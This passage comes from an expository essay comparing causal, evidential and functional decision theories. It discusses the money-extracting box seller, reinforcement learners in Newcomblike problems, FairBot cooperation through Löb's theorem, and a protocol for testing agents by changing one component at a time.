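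A population of only FDT agents averages 3, while one of only CDT agents averages 1. So FDT can be the better theory for everyone to have and still lose ground to CDT in a mixed population. In an evolutionary contest, FDT and CDT agents can differ in the counterfactuals they use, but the outcome also depends on how well the players recognise each other. If the agents make observations before they choose, they also differ in whether they update on them.

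### Betting

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer avoid populations in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't choose, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

Let *q* be the CDT buyer's probability that the seller predicted he would choose the first box. He expects to gain (1 − *q*) × $3 − $1 by buying that box. The same formula applies to the second box, with its own probability. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of them is no higher than one half, and he expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying the corresponding box. But the seller predicts his choice correctly three times in four and leaves that box empty, so he loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25).

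The causalist's usual excuse is much weaker here. Someone who refuses to buy gets $0 whatever the boxes contain, so she isn't better off because of what the seller put in them, and the buyer could have had the same $0. After each purchase, he can still say that he picked the box that looked better given what he believed about the seller's prediction. But he is also in the uncomfortable position of believing that his best option will lose him money on average.

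This design varies only the counterfactuals. The buyer observes nothing relevant before choosing, so updating makes no difference, and he has no chance to commit. But EDT and FDT agents both refuse to buy, so the case counts against CDT without showing that an agent needs logical counterfactuals.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which the buyer can opt out. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A CDT buyer expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday, so he pays. He loses $0.20 for certain, when he could have lost nothing by refusing both the cancellation and the boxes.

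The opt-out is a form of commitment, and the buyer wants it on Monday, even though the prediction has already been made, because it would stop his later self from making a bad purchase. Clifton and DiGiovanni mention a possible defence of CDT in a footnote, based on time-slice rationality. On this view, the buyer on Monday and the buyer on Tuesday are different decision-makers, and neither is irrational just because together they lose money. This weakens the sure loss as an objection to CDT, but the $0.25 loss on Tuesday remains.

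### Learning from rewards

An agent could also learn how to act by trial and error, without a built-in decision theory. James Bell and colleagues studied such agents in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), in settings where the reward can depend on the agent's policy as well as its act. For example, a predictor might know that the agent takes one box 80% of the time, without knowing what the agent will do this time. The agents keep a running estimate of each act's reward and mostly take the act with the highest estimate.

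Bell and colleagues prove that such an agent can settle on a policy only if the policy is ratifiable, meaning that no other act would do better given that policy. Taking one box every time fails this condition if the predictor foresees the policy but not the agent's experiments, because taking both boxes would then earn more. This is also why an agent exploring at random learns to take both boxes. The learner therefore can't settle on the policy that would earn it the most money. In some environments, such as Death in Damascus, it may never settle on a policy at all.

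These learners don't reason about causes, but they behave like CDT agents because their experiments measure the effect of an act with the prediction held fixed. If the predictor could foresee each experiment too, they would find that taking one box pays more.

Bell and colleagues kept the learning rule the same and changed the environment. They didn't compare kinds of counterfactual, and their agents couldn't commit themselves. The infra-Bayesian learners described in 2026 differ from ordinary ones in two ways, because they choose whole policies and prepare for the worst case, so a difference in results wouldn't show which change was responsible.

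### Programs that read each other

Mihaly Barasz and colleagues studied programs that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), they describe FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots might seem likely to wait for each other forever, but they cooperate:

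1. If PA proves that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, each program finds the proof and cooperates.
2. PA can establish this by examining the code. So it proves "if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot does".
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
4. Each program finds this proof and cooperates.

The same theorem led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5 bill. Here it produces a good result, and the two programs don't need identical code. If PA proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though it would gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, to defect in that case while still cooperating with FairBot and with copies of itself.

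The design gives every player the power to commit, although the results are sometimes taken as support for logical decision theories. Suppose a CDT agent has to submit a program to play against FairBot, with the payoffs from the evolutionary example. FairBot will read her program, so her choice of program causally affects its move. She gets 3 if she submits another FairBot and 1 if she submits a program that always defects. Ordinary causal reasoning therefore leads her to submit FairBot, and she decides this before the other program scans her code.

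### Changing one thing at a time

Most of these comparisons change several things together, or change something other than the agent's way of reasoning. A better test would start from one agent and replace one component at a time: how she evaluates her options, whether she updates on what she sees, or whether she can bind herself. A possible protocol is:

1. **Choose the problems first.** Fix the list of problems and their weights before calculating any results, and exclude any problem that names a theory.
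2. **Match the beliefs.** Give every agent the same goals and the same true beliefs about the set-up, including how accurate the predictor is. Beliefs about what she will do can't be the same for everyone, because a CDT agent who knows herself expects to take both boxes.
3. **Match the computing power.** Allow every agent and every predictor the same resources in each version of the test.
4. **Fix the scan time.** Record when the predictor gathers her information, when the agent hears of the problem, and when she can first bind herself.
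5. **Replace one component and run the test again.**
6. **Report more than one score.** Give the average result before the agent observes anything and the average after each observation.

More computing power can be a disadvantage. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a version of Slepnev's game with a limit of 3 instead of 10. Two players each name a number, and they get nothing if the total exceeds 3. A player who knows that the other will predict her can name 2, and the perfect predictor can then do no better than name 1. If a theory lost this game while running on the better computer, we couldn't tell whether the theory or the extra computing power caused the loss.

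The cases in this section allow several changes of a single component:

| Agent | Problem | Change | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes at $1 each | Replace causal hypotheticals with FDT's | −$0.25 | $0 |
| CDT | Two boxes at $1 each | Replace causal hypotheticals with conditioning | −$0.25 | $0 |
| EDT | Coin, box and light | Choose a policy before updating | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
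| EDT | Coin, box and light | Let her bind herself before she looks | −$1,000 | $1,000 |

The two changes to the EDT agent have the same effect, so someone who tried only one might give it too much credit. To separate them, the tester would have to show the agent the light before telling her about the problem, so that she has no time to bind herself. FDT's hypotheticals and conditioning give the same result with the seller's two boxes, but different results in the cosmic ray problem, provided the agent starts out expecting to take the $1. The four versions of Newcomb's problem, with or without notice and with opaque or transparent boxes, allow more comparisons like these.

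The protocol couldn't determine whether averages taken before or after the observations matter more. It also couldn't show whether a real agent could work out what depends on her decision function, because the tester has to put that information into the FDT agent's graph by hand. A mistake in the graph would look like a fault in the theory.

Nor could it choose between FDT and updateless EDT when they act alike in every problem on the list.
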